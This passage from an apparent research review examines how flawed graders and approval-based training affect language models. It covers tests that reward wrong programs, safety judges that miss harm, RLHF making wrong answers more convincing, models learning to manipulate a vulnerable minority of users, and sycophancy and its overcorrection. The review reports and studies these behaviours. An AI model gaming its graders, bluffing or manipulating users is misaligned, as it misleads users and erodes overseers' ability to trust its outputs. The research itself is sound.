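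After 400 training steps, the second group scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence. But the weak tests inflated training scores by 8.37 points. About 9% of the programs that the weak tests rewarded failed the extra tests. Zhang audited all 2,821 of these failures and found that roughly half the programs were wrong, while the rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the extra tests.

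The wrong programs seem to have come from the starting models. Before this training, the models already made most of the same characteristic errors, and the share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow during training. Runs twice as long on two other model families also showed no growth, although the test for one family was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. These results fit the small carry-over that Yue and Vance found for single wrong answers, since a wrong program that passes three particular tests is of little use on the next problem.

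Two other studies that Zhang discusses help to explain when a gap is dangerous. Rad and colleagues model training with an unreliable checker and find that wrong answers spread when

share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted < 0

A test suite that accepts 95% of right programs and 15% of wrong ones is far from this point. Egashira and colleagues planted systematic errors in arithmetic training, and performance either levelled off lower or, at worst, collapsed completely, depending more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. These results are compatible if the condition can hold on average but fail for one kind of question. On buggy programs, for example, answering "correct" without checking is always rewarded, while an honest attempt is rewarded only when it succeeds.

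### Harm that a safety judge misses

When training removes the faults a judge detects, the faults it misses make up a larger share of those that remain, even if there are fewer of them. Suppose a model gives 100 harmful answers, of which a judge catches 80 and misses 20. If training reduces these to 10 caught and 10 missed, the missed share rises from 20% to 50%, although the number of missed answers has halved.

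In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with a commercial judge that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. The judge had confidently passed 11% of the responses that humans had labelled harmful. The researchers then used its probabilities as training rewards and measured the harm it missed with a second safety model. This missed harm fell in all eleven runs, clearly in seven, but it made up a larger share of the remaining harm in most comparisons.

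The same judge had a worse effect when the researchers turned its probabilities into a pass or a fail. In the two Llama runs with this reward, missed harm as a share of all responses to harmful prompts rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Both runs still did better than the original model on HarmBench, a standard test of whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but a second test showed no improvement. Pass/fail scores gave the model less to learn from, since all responses to the same prompt received the same score in 92% of groups, compared with 70–75% when the reward was a probability. The researchers did not test whether this caused the difference.

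How much harm the judge missed is uncertain. When people checked responses that the second model had flagged and the judge had confidently passed, they called only 13% harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. Across the whole check, ten confidently passed responses were harmful according to the final human labels. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten, so a stronger judge would have been a poor safeguard in these cases.

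### Repairs

Extra or stronger judges help only if they do not share the original judge's blind spots. The fixes that worked either removed a systematic error or changed what training rewarded.

Zhao and colleagues retrained their judge on 160,000 existing examples plus 20,000 new ones, each consisting of only the first sentence of a model-written solution, labelled as wrong. The new judge accepted almost none of the empty responses, including ones not in its training data, and still agreed closely with people on ordinary answers. Asking judges to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote, gave no reliable protection.

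During training, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded honest work generously, so that the model became good at it, and then cut the reward. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained this way ended with 78–82% honest verdicts, compared with 20–47% for models trained with the lower reward from the start. The method requires a checker that can recognise honest work, and the researchers tested it only on logic puzzles.

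Developers can also look for patterned errors before training begins. Zhang drew 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and compared the two sets of tests. The results predicted well which problems would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Just 18 of the 250 problems accounted for about half of those rewards. For judges, Yue and Vance recommend a small-scale version of the first view's method, in which developers collect the answers that an untrained student gives consistently and count how many the judge rejects for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most answers to one kind of question, the student will probably stop giving them.

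Yue and Vance taught models when to say "I don't know" without using a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained student and rewarded the majority answer if at least 20 agreed. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, students trained this way scored within 0.2 points, on a scale of 0 to 100, of those trained with the answer key. They refused to answer only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they had known. The method did worse on one set of questions for one student, which was often confidently wrong on them. Developers therefore still need some correct labels to decide how much agreement to require.

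### What would settle it for frontier models

The students in the controlled experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and trained for a few hundred steps on short tasks. Much larger models might inherit fewer of a judge's flaws, or more. In OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. But if a student inherits only the errors it can represent, as Li and Cai showed for simple learners, a more capable student may pick up patterns that a smaller one cannot. At the extreme, a student with an accurate model of its judge could predict the verdict on each new question, and would then inherit even isolated mistakes.

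A developer could test this by planting errors in one large training run, on a copy of the model that it does not intend to release. Suppose the training tasks fall into 200 recognisable kinds, which the developer divides at random into four groups of 50. In the first group, the grader rejects most of the correct work. In the second, it accepts wrong work that shares a recognisable form. In the third, it makes equally many errors, but on individual tasks chosen at random. It judges the fourth group correctly. The developer would then test the model on new tasks of every kind, with reliable answers, to measure how much of each error had carried over. Because the kinds of task are assigned to groups at random, the developer would not need to repeat an expensive run many times.

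The test should include long tasks, where a habit can be rewarded many times, and the developer should repeat the measurements as training continues and at several model sizes. As a warning sign, Zhang suggests watching for growth in the share of cases where every rewarded attempt at a task is wrong. If isolated errors still carried over at the 1–9% that Yue and Vance measured, developers could concentrate on finding patterned ones. If that rate rose with model size or longer training, a judge that was right on average would no longer be good enough, even if people could see no pattern in its mistakes.

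## Does training on human approval teach models to mislead people?

To mislead people, a model has to exploit mistakes that people make, not only those of an automated judge. Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to do this. Researchers often cite their results as a natural example of the problem, but a later reanalysis found serious faults in the models' training.

### The experiment

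In the programming task, a model earned reward for passing the two easiest tests. In the reading task, it read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about the passage, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models for this task. One imitated people's verdicts on such answers and arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots.

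People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions per set-up, without knowing which version of the model had produced them. For the reading task, 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

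| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The last two columns give the evaluators' false positive rates on only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the two versions are compared on the same questions.

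When evaluators accept 65.1% of wrong answers instead of 41.0%, an accepted answer is less likely to be right. The chance falls from 65% to 54% if half of all answers are right and evaluators accept 75% of the right ones in both cases.

The outputs had changed, and the evaluators had not become lazier. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Before training, the model in the reading task often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. After training, it still invented evidence, but made it plausible and kept the argument consistent. In the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed all four tests that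 an evaluator wrote, but only 26.8% of the full set.

The model had never seen those four tests. It had learned to pass easy tests, and people under time pressure write easy tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the flawed rewards.

### Missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they reran the original code on the reading task, the trained models answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. Looking for the reason, they found that the code cut the text off after 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average story. GPT-4o judged that about 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the questions.

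Neither reward model received any of the story. The model being trained therefore usually could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it. The model being trained could still earn more reward by arguing more convincingly.

Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, gave the whole story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model argue before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original version it had fallen slightly while reward rose.

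They did not rerun the other two set-ups or repeat the human study. The code for the programming set-up also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and it limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

The original researchers replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. They had deliberately left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate people who lack the time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues object that the earlier studies that inspired this choice gave judges other help, such as marking which quotations really came from the story. Another problem with the reply is that the evaluators in the human study did have the story, so a reward model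 without it imitates them poorly. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them, but nothing in the paper warns readers that the stories were missing or cut short.

### What is left of the result

The reading experiments show that training makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to real people when the model cannot find the truth and its reward depends on sounding right. This case suggests that developers can create those conditions without noticing. The experiments no longer support the broader claim that a standard, competently run RLHF process makes models more misleading.

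These results also provide little evidence about a model that knows the right answer and argues for a wrong one, because the model tested usually didn't know the right answer. It was still exploiting its supervisors, but a more capable model that knew the right answer could give it instead.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues goes too far in attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as reward rose, so by their own definition the reward hacking was gone even without the text. Something else, perhaps the newer model or the instruction to argue first, must have contributed to its disappearance.

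Accuracy doesn't measure the false positive rate, which is how often people accept wrong answers. A model that gets 72% of questions right still gets 28% wrong, and training may have made those wrong answers more persuasive. Nobody has tested whether people accept the repaired model's wrong answers, so the critique removes the evidence for the original claim about reading but doesn't establish the opposite.

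The programming result is more convincing because the reward reasonably approximated how the students judged, and the students evaluated the same kind of program that training had favoured. But the result is based on only ten evaluators, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### When users give the ratings

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can teach a model to mislead. They think this has already happened in commercial products, but through feedback from users, whereas standard RLHF relies on feedback from paid annotators.

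Annotators judge answers to other people's questions, usually with written instructions and sometimes with a second person checking, whereas users rate answers to their own questions. Users may want to hear a particular answer, rarely check the one they get, and rate it before they find out whether the advice worked. The model also has a good deal of information about the user from the conversation before the user rates its answer.

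In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied shopping assistants trained with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction. The user asked for a product with a certain feature and could see only the prices. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, was told that it lacked it, or was not told either way. The table shows how often a model based on Llama 3 claimed that the feature was present.

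| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The main objection to the reading experiments does not apply to the last row, because here the assistant had the correct information and contradicted it. But the set-up made the false claim unusually hard for users to detect. They could not check it, and the training used satisfaction ratings given before they could have discovered the truth. Training on ratings collected after the product arrived would have penalized the same claim.

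Users also differ, and a model can treat them differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users approve of manipulative replies 90% of the time, that other users approve of them 20% of the time, and that both groups approve of honest replies 60% of the time.

| Behaviour | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 60.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 21.4% |
| Manipulates only the susceptible 2% | 60.6% |

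The third strategy gets the most approval, but a developer watching average approval would see it rise by only 0.6 points. In conversations with susceptible users, the advantage is 30 points, so those conversations still provide a strong training signal.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with the others. Extra safety training and AI judges that filtered out bad replies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation. The study shows that training can produce this targeting when vulnerable users exist, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how many real people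 are vulnerable in the same way.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model then widely used in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

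OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The case does show that approval can fail as a final check as well as a training signal, because the users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI soon had to withdraw it.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The usual explanation is that people reward it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people comparing two answers were more likely to prefer one that matched the user's views. People and reward models also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Shapira and colleagues start from raters who prefer agreement and derive how optimisation amplifies that preference.

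More recent measurements suggest that this explanation is incomplete. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families and different stages of training. It separately measured two behaviours that earlier studies had often treated as one.

One habit is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every model did this before any training on people's preferences. They even gave more weight to a professor's claim than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. Human writing contains many claims followed by agreement, which may be enough to teach the habit.

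Models may also give up an answer when the user objects. In one experiment, each model answered a question and was then told, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models that had only learned to continue text mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up more of them, and the released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had been least confident in. But this behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, before any preference training. Preference training then reduced it in one model family, while it kept growing in another.

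So training on human approval is not the only source of sycophancy, at least in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions. It could still contribute indirectly if the example answers came from other models that had been trained this way.

Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. They measure a model's lead, which is how strongly it prefers its own answer to the one the user suggests, in log-odds, and how much the suggestion reduces that lead. Suppose a suggestion reduces it by 1.5 units. A model that gives the right answer an 88% chance and the wrong one 12% has a lead of 2 units, so it keeps its answer. A model at 60% and 40% has a lead of only 0.4, so it switches, even though the suggestion moved both models equally. Later training stages made models' leads much larger, so in reply to a single question they changed their answers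 less often while giving the user's claim no less weight.

### What it does to people, and whether they like it

Sycophancy can mislead people even when every statement is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), 557 people tried to discover the rule behind sets of three numbers. They each saw 2-4-6, stated a guess, and then received more examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even.

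Suppose someone trying to work out a rule for number sequences guesses "even numbers that go up by two". The example 8-10-12 feels like confirmation, but it fits both the guess and the real rule, so it can't show which is right. The example 2-8-14 would have exposed the mistake, because it fits the real rule but not the guess. Batista and Griffiths prove that if a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's current guess, even a perfectly rational user who takes them for a fair sample will grow more certain without getting closer to the truth.

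| How the chatbot chose examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Told to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Told to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Told to confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.1 with no instruction on choosing examples | 5.9% |

The ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to confirm every guess. The study does not show that it was trying to please users, since offering another example of a pattern someone has just described is also a natural way to continue a conversation. People testing their own guesses also tend to look for confirming examples, so the chatbot repeated its users' mistake and did not help them correct it.

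Sycophantic AI can also affect people's relationships and opinions. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that after discussing a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and thought it less biased. Batista and Griffiths recount that in a study by Rathje and colleagues, people who had sycophantic conversations about politics became more extreme and more certain, and rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality.

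In surveys, people say they value truthfulness in AI above almost anything else. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, examined whether people's ratings of AI match that preference. They tested GPT-5.4-mini without added instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. On a standard set of questions where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the unmodified version 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%.

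Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified version. A developer who chose by users' ratings would reject the objective version, even though it best withstood pressure.

That does not mean people prefer false answers, because the discussions had no correct answers and the accuracy figures come from a separate test. The objective version may also have been colder, so people may have disliked its tone rather than its independence. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users more than 70% of the time on tests of opinion. When a model is already this agreeable, ratings like these would discourage developers from making it more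 independent but would not push it much further towards flattery.

### How sycophantic current models are

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations with a simulated user who kept up realistic pressure over five messages. In one case, the user is anxious about a performance review and wants help justifying manipulated test data. An AI judge checked the models' replies for unwarranted agreement, praise or advice. Its scores agreed with people's scores about as well as people's scores agreed with each other.

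In the 390 scenarios on sycophancy, failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4%. About a third of the failures were severe. In 94% of the cases the judge cited, the failure came after the model's first reply, so a single-question test would have missed most of them.

The researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, when only one made a particular model fail, kept that one. These figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often users meet the problem in everyday use.

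The models also respond strongly to instructions. When a prompt told them to put accuracy first, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% and Gemini's from 64.4% to 7.4%. The models were evidently able to avoid sycophancy but often didn't by default. However, the same prompt made them colder. In a separate set of scenarios, Gemini ignored or distorted what users had said about their feelings and circumstances 41.8% of the time, up from 5.5%. A longer prompt that also asked for proportionate warmth avoided this, but left Gemini sycophantic in 24.9% of scenarios. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

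### Resisting too much

A model can overcorrect by becoming cold or, more seriously, by disagreeing with users who are right. If developers test only on false claims by users, a model that always disagrees will get a perfect score. But if users are right 70% of the time in ordinary use, the same model will be wrong 70% of the time.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user merely objected, and how often it corrected a wrong answer when given real evidence. They then trained four open models to withstand objections. On a fact-checking task, the rate at which Llama 3.1 gave up correct answers fell by 32.9 percentage points. But the model also accepted evidence much less often, by 53.7 points when the evidence came as a reference note and 48.9 points when the user presented it as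 their own view.

Training on both skills at once reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Llama 3.1 still failed to improve on both in one of four question sets, and Qwen3, which had rarely given in to begin with, failed in three. The two behaviours rely on many of the same mechanisms inside the models, which would help explain why training on one disturbs the other.

Simple instructions can overshoot as well. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, asked six models yes-or-no debate questions and added a remark leaning one way or the other. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of a ratio:

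score = log₁₀ (share of "yes" answers when the user leans towards yes / share when the user leans towards no)

A model that answers "yes" 80% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second scores 0.3. A model that ignores the user's view scores 0. When users sounded certain, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged −0.35, which corresponds to answering "yes" less than half as often when the user leaned towards yes. Its answers depended on users' opinions, as they would if it were flattering them, but in the opposite direction.

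Telling the models not to be sycophantic helped some and made others worse. A better method had each model work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought most scores close to zero, but it pushed Claude Haiku's score slightly further below zero.

Developers can avoid the crudest form of overcorrection, in which a model always disagrees with the user, by balancing the training data. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), each question appears once with a user who believes a wrong answer and once with a user who believes the right one. The preferred reply disagrees with the first user and agrees with the second. To do well on this data, a model has to judge whether the user's claim is correct, which it must also do to correct a supervisor's mistakes.

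### What would settle the dispute

The easiest useful step would be to finish the experiment that Chandna and colleagues began. Their repaired model reached 72% accuracy. Researchers could show people its wrong answers from before and after training, give them the passage and the same three-minute limit, and measure how often they accept those answers.

A fuller trial would start with a current model that can answer many of the questions without any reward for persuading people. Researchers would train four copies with the full text available throughout. Annotators working under a time limit would reward the first copy, and users rating answers to their own questions would reward the second. The third would be rewarded for answers that are actually correct. The fourth would receive random ratings, to show the effect of the extra training by itself. New evaluators would then judge all four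 without knowing which was which.

The comparison has to use questions that every copy gets wrong, because if training raises accuracy, the remaining mistakes will tend to be on harder questions, where people are easier to fool whatever the model does. As in the trial of AI critics, detecting a ten-point change in the false positive rate would take almost 400 verdicts on wrong answers for each copy. With models that are right 72% of the time, that means at least 1,400 questions, and more if the copies get different questions wrong.

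Researchers should also separate the questions the starting model could answer from those it could not. If the first copy misled people more than the third only on questions it could not answer, it would have learned to bluff, and better information might be enough to prevent this. If it did so on questions it had been able to answer, training on annotators' approval would have taught it to give up correct answers, as Wen and colleagues feared. If only the second copy became more misleading, developers could keep using annotators' judgements much as they do now, but would need to stop rewarding models for users' ratings.

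## Does exploiting a supervisor require theory of mind?

An AI can exploit its supervisors without theory of mind, psychologists' term for the ability to predict or influence others by representing what they believe and want. The robot hand found the camera angle by trial and error, and student models picked up a judge's blind spot from a dozen verdicts. Because reward alone can be enough, limiting what an AI knows about people, as the second view proposes, cannot prevent all exploitation. It might still prevent the kinds that depend on understanding a supervisor, such as fooling someone at the first attempt, before the AI has any reward to learn from.

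Suppose a reviewer approves every test report that contains a graph, because she takes a graph as a sign that someone ran the tests. Three AIs could exploit this in different ways.

| What the AI has learned | What it does | What it does when she stops trusting graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs earn reward | Adds a graph to every report | Keeps adding graphs until new rewards change the habit |
| How to predict her verdicts | Drafts several reports and submits the one she is most likely to approve | Keeps choosing graphs until it has new verdicts to learn from |
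| Why she approves reports | Looks for something that will convince her that someone ran the tests | Looks for another sign that she trusts |

The AI with the habit knows nothing about the reviewer. The AI that predicts her verdicts has a supervisor model, but it doesn't have to represent the belief behind those verdicts. Only the AI that knows why she approves reports is using theory of mind. Hiding facts about people from the other two would achieve little, because they can learn everything they need from her verdicts.

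### Knowing what someone believes, and using it

The classic test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A child is told that Sally puts a marble in a basket and that someone moves it to a box while she isn't looking. The child is then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who answers "in the basket" has distinguished Sally's belief from the facts.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recount how researchers came to disagree about what such tests show in language models. Early studies, including one by Kosinski, found that models could answer written versions correctly. Ullman and others then found that small changes to the stories made the answers unreliable, which suggested that the models had no robust understanding of belief. Researchers later assembled larger sets of tests. Strachan and colleagues, for example,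 tested whether models notice when someone breaks a social norm. A correct answer about Sally is still weak evidence that a model understands belief, because the model could reach it without any notion of belief by following the rule "people look for things where they last saw them".

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests a model's ability to infer what someone believes separately from its ability to use that inference. It contains 1,147 two-sentence stories, written with the help of language models. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, once the model is told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

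The leading models correctly identified what people knew more than 95% of the time. When the models had to predict what those people would do, the accuracy of most, including GPT-5, fell by at least 30%, and judging whether the behaviour was reasonable was usually harder still. GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on knowledge, 41% on predicting behaviour and 22% on judging it. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model was making a consistent mistake, usually predicting that people would act on facts they had no way of knowing. The best score on predicting behaviour was 84%, from o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers.

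GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may have closed the gap. Where the gap remains, it is likely to interfere with correction. For example, a coding assistant might say, when asked, that its reviewer hasn't seen the error log, but still write a report that makes sense only to someone who has.

### Predicting a person and planning to change their mind

A model can predict what Mary will do without trying to influence her. Moore and colleagues tested whether a model can find out what someone believes and then plan how to change those beliefs, an ability they call planning theory of mind. They built a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target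 doesn't know four of them.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target initially prefers C. The target likes fast development, safety and public trust. If the persuader reveals that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, the target switches to A. If the persuader also reveals that B increases both speed and public trust, the target chooses B and the persuader loses. Every game has this structure, so the persuader fails by revealing either nothing or everything.

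Blind luck rarely works. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are ruinous and five make no difference. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, wins with probability

(7/9)^n × (1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both ruinous facts, and the second is the chance that both necessary ones then come up. The result peaks at 7.5% when n = 6.

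The persuaders were either people or OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In half of the conditions, they could see what the target knew and valued, and in the others they had to ask or work it out. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the second, people played the same role with values the researchers had assigned them. In the third, people followed their own values.

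| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

When the program's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. People did much better. They asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, often giving away too much.

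o3 persuaded human targets more often than human persuaders did in all four conditions, although the difference was statistically significant only when the target's knowledge and values were visible. It hardly tried to find out what people thought. When role-players' knowledge and values were hidden, it asked 0.4 questions per game and still won about half the time. The facts it revealed in those games would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time.

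People were easier to persuade for several reasons. They volunteered information that the program would not have revealed. They also seem to have gone along with the persuader when two options looked equally good, whereas the program kept its first choice. In the third experiment, persuaders could change what people valued as well as what they knew. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems.

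Not all of this persuasion was exploitation. The role-players never chose an option worse for them than the program's choice would have been, and in 19% of games they chose a better one, because some proposals suited both sides.

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 showed no evidence of planning theory of mind and did not need it to persuade people. They suggest that it relies on associations between cues and behaviour, whereas people can also reason about the beliefs that cause behaviour. They acknowledge other possible explanations for its failure with the program, such as weak planning over several steps or difficulty with such an unhelpful partner. The 65% success rate when everything was visible suggests that o3 could use information about a target's mind but was bad at obtaining it. The experiments with people were small. The 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers had to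 exclude more than half of the games in the third experiment, mostly because the target's first choice did not match their stated values. o3 dates from April 2025, so its failure is weak evidence of what the best models can do now.

For an AI in training, the supervisor's mind is closer to shown than hidden, because the AI receives many verdicts from the same graders and developers publish long accounts of what they want. Correcting a particular person's mistake is closer to the hidden condition, because the AI has to find out what that person has missed. A model with o3's profile could therefore be better at winning approval than at noticing what its supervisor needs to hear.

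### Does sycophancy depend on an idea of the user?

Sycophancy seems to require some theory of mind, because a flatterer has to know what the other person wants to hear. Three papers from 2026 examined what happens inside models or what changes their behaviour, and their results depend on the kind of sycophancy.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied models that tell people they did nothing wrong in a quarrel when they were at fault. The researchers asked the models to describe the person behind each message. In answers about personal advice and conflicts, the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation".

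What a model writes about its assumptions may not reflect how it produces its replies. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for directions in the models' internal activations that tracked each assumption, and pushed the activations along those directions while the model wrote. Replies became more validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, and less validating when they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help. This is evidence that something like a representation of the user influences the reply, although the researchers caution that the directions may also capture features of language that accompany an assumption.

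That account of the user also seems wrong. The researchers showed people questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance. When the question went to another person, 94% of responses named reassurance or emotional support as the main thing to expect, compared with 58% when it went to an AI. The models had learned from conversations between people and did not adjust for this difference. If this explanation is right, such a model misjudges its users, and better information about them would make it less sycophantic.

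The same interventions had only weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes a wrong one. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They ran each question with and without a remark such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activations from the run without the remark into the run with it, one layer at a time, and checked which layers restored the correct answer.

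In Llama 3.1, the user's opinion began to affect the outcome around layer 12 of 32, but the model did not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A few attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, carried the opinion in these earlier layers. Disabling a small set of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on questions asked without an opinion. Mostly the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so they did more than copy text.

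When the user only objected and asked "Are you sure?", a largely different set of heads was involved. Several of them encoded the model's original answer, apparently to suppress it.

Every opinion in these tests came from the user, so the heads might respond to what the user believes or merely to the fact that someone has proposed an answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) varied the source. They gave four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a wrong claim from the user, a neutral third party, an expert or a lookup tool. The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answers usually adopted the source's. The user still had somewhat more influence than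 a neutral third party.

The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. This made little difference, even though a separate check showed that the models understood the instruction. The result counts against the idea that a model works out, on the spot, what will please the reader. But the researchers told the models in both conditions that their score depended only on accuracy, so neither condition gave them a reason to flatter. The test also cannot rule out a habit left by earlier training on approval, since such a habit would not depend on who sees the answer.

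Shapira and colleagues argue that factual sycophancy is ordinary learning from context that gives the user's word too much weight. In two small open models, they found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic but also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their other abilities hardly changed. Among the larger models, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 also adopted fewer suggestions from credible sources, 27% compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct.

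The researchers found no consistent sign that the same weights support excessive praise or validation, which fits the results of Cheng and colleagues. Validation appears to depend on modeling what the user wants, while deference on facts can arise from treating any claim in the conversation as evidence. Keeping knowledge of people out of a model might therefore change how it comforts users but do much less to stop it from accepting their mistakes.

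### Reasoning about the grader

Many graders are programs, which have no beliefs. A model can reason about such a grader and exploit its blind spots without any theory of mind. The term "metagaming" covers this kind of reasoning as well as reasoning about people.

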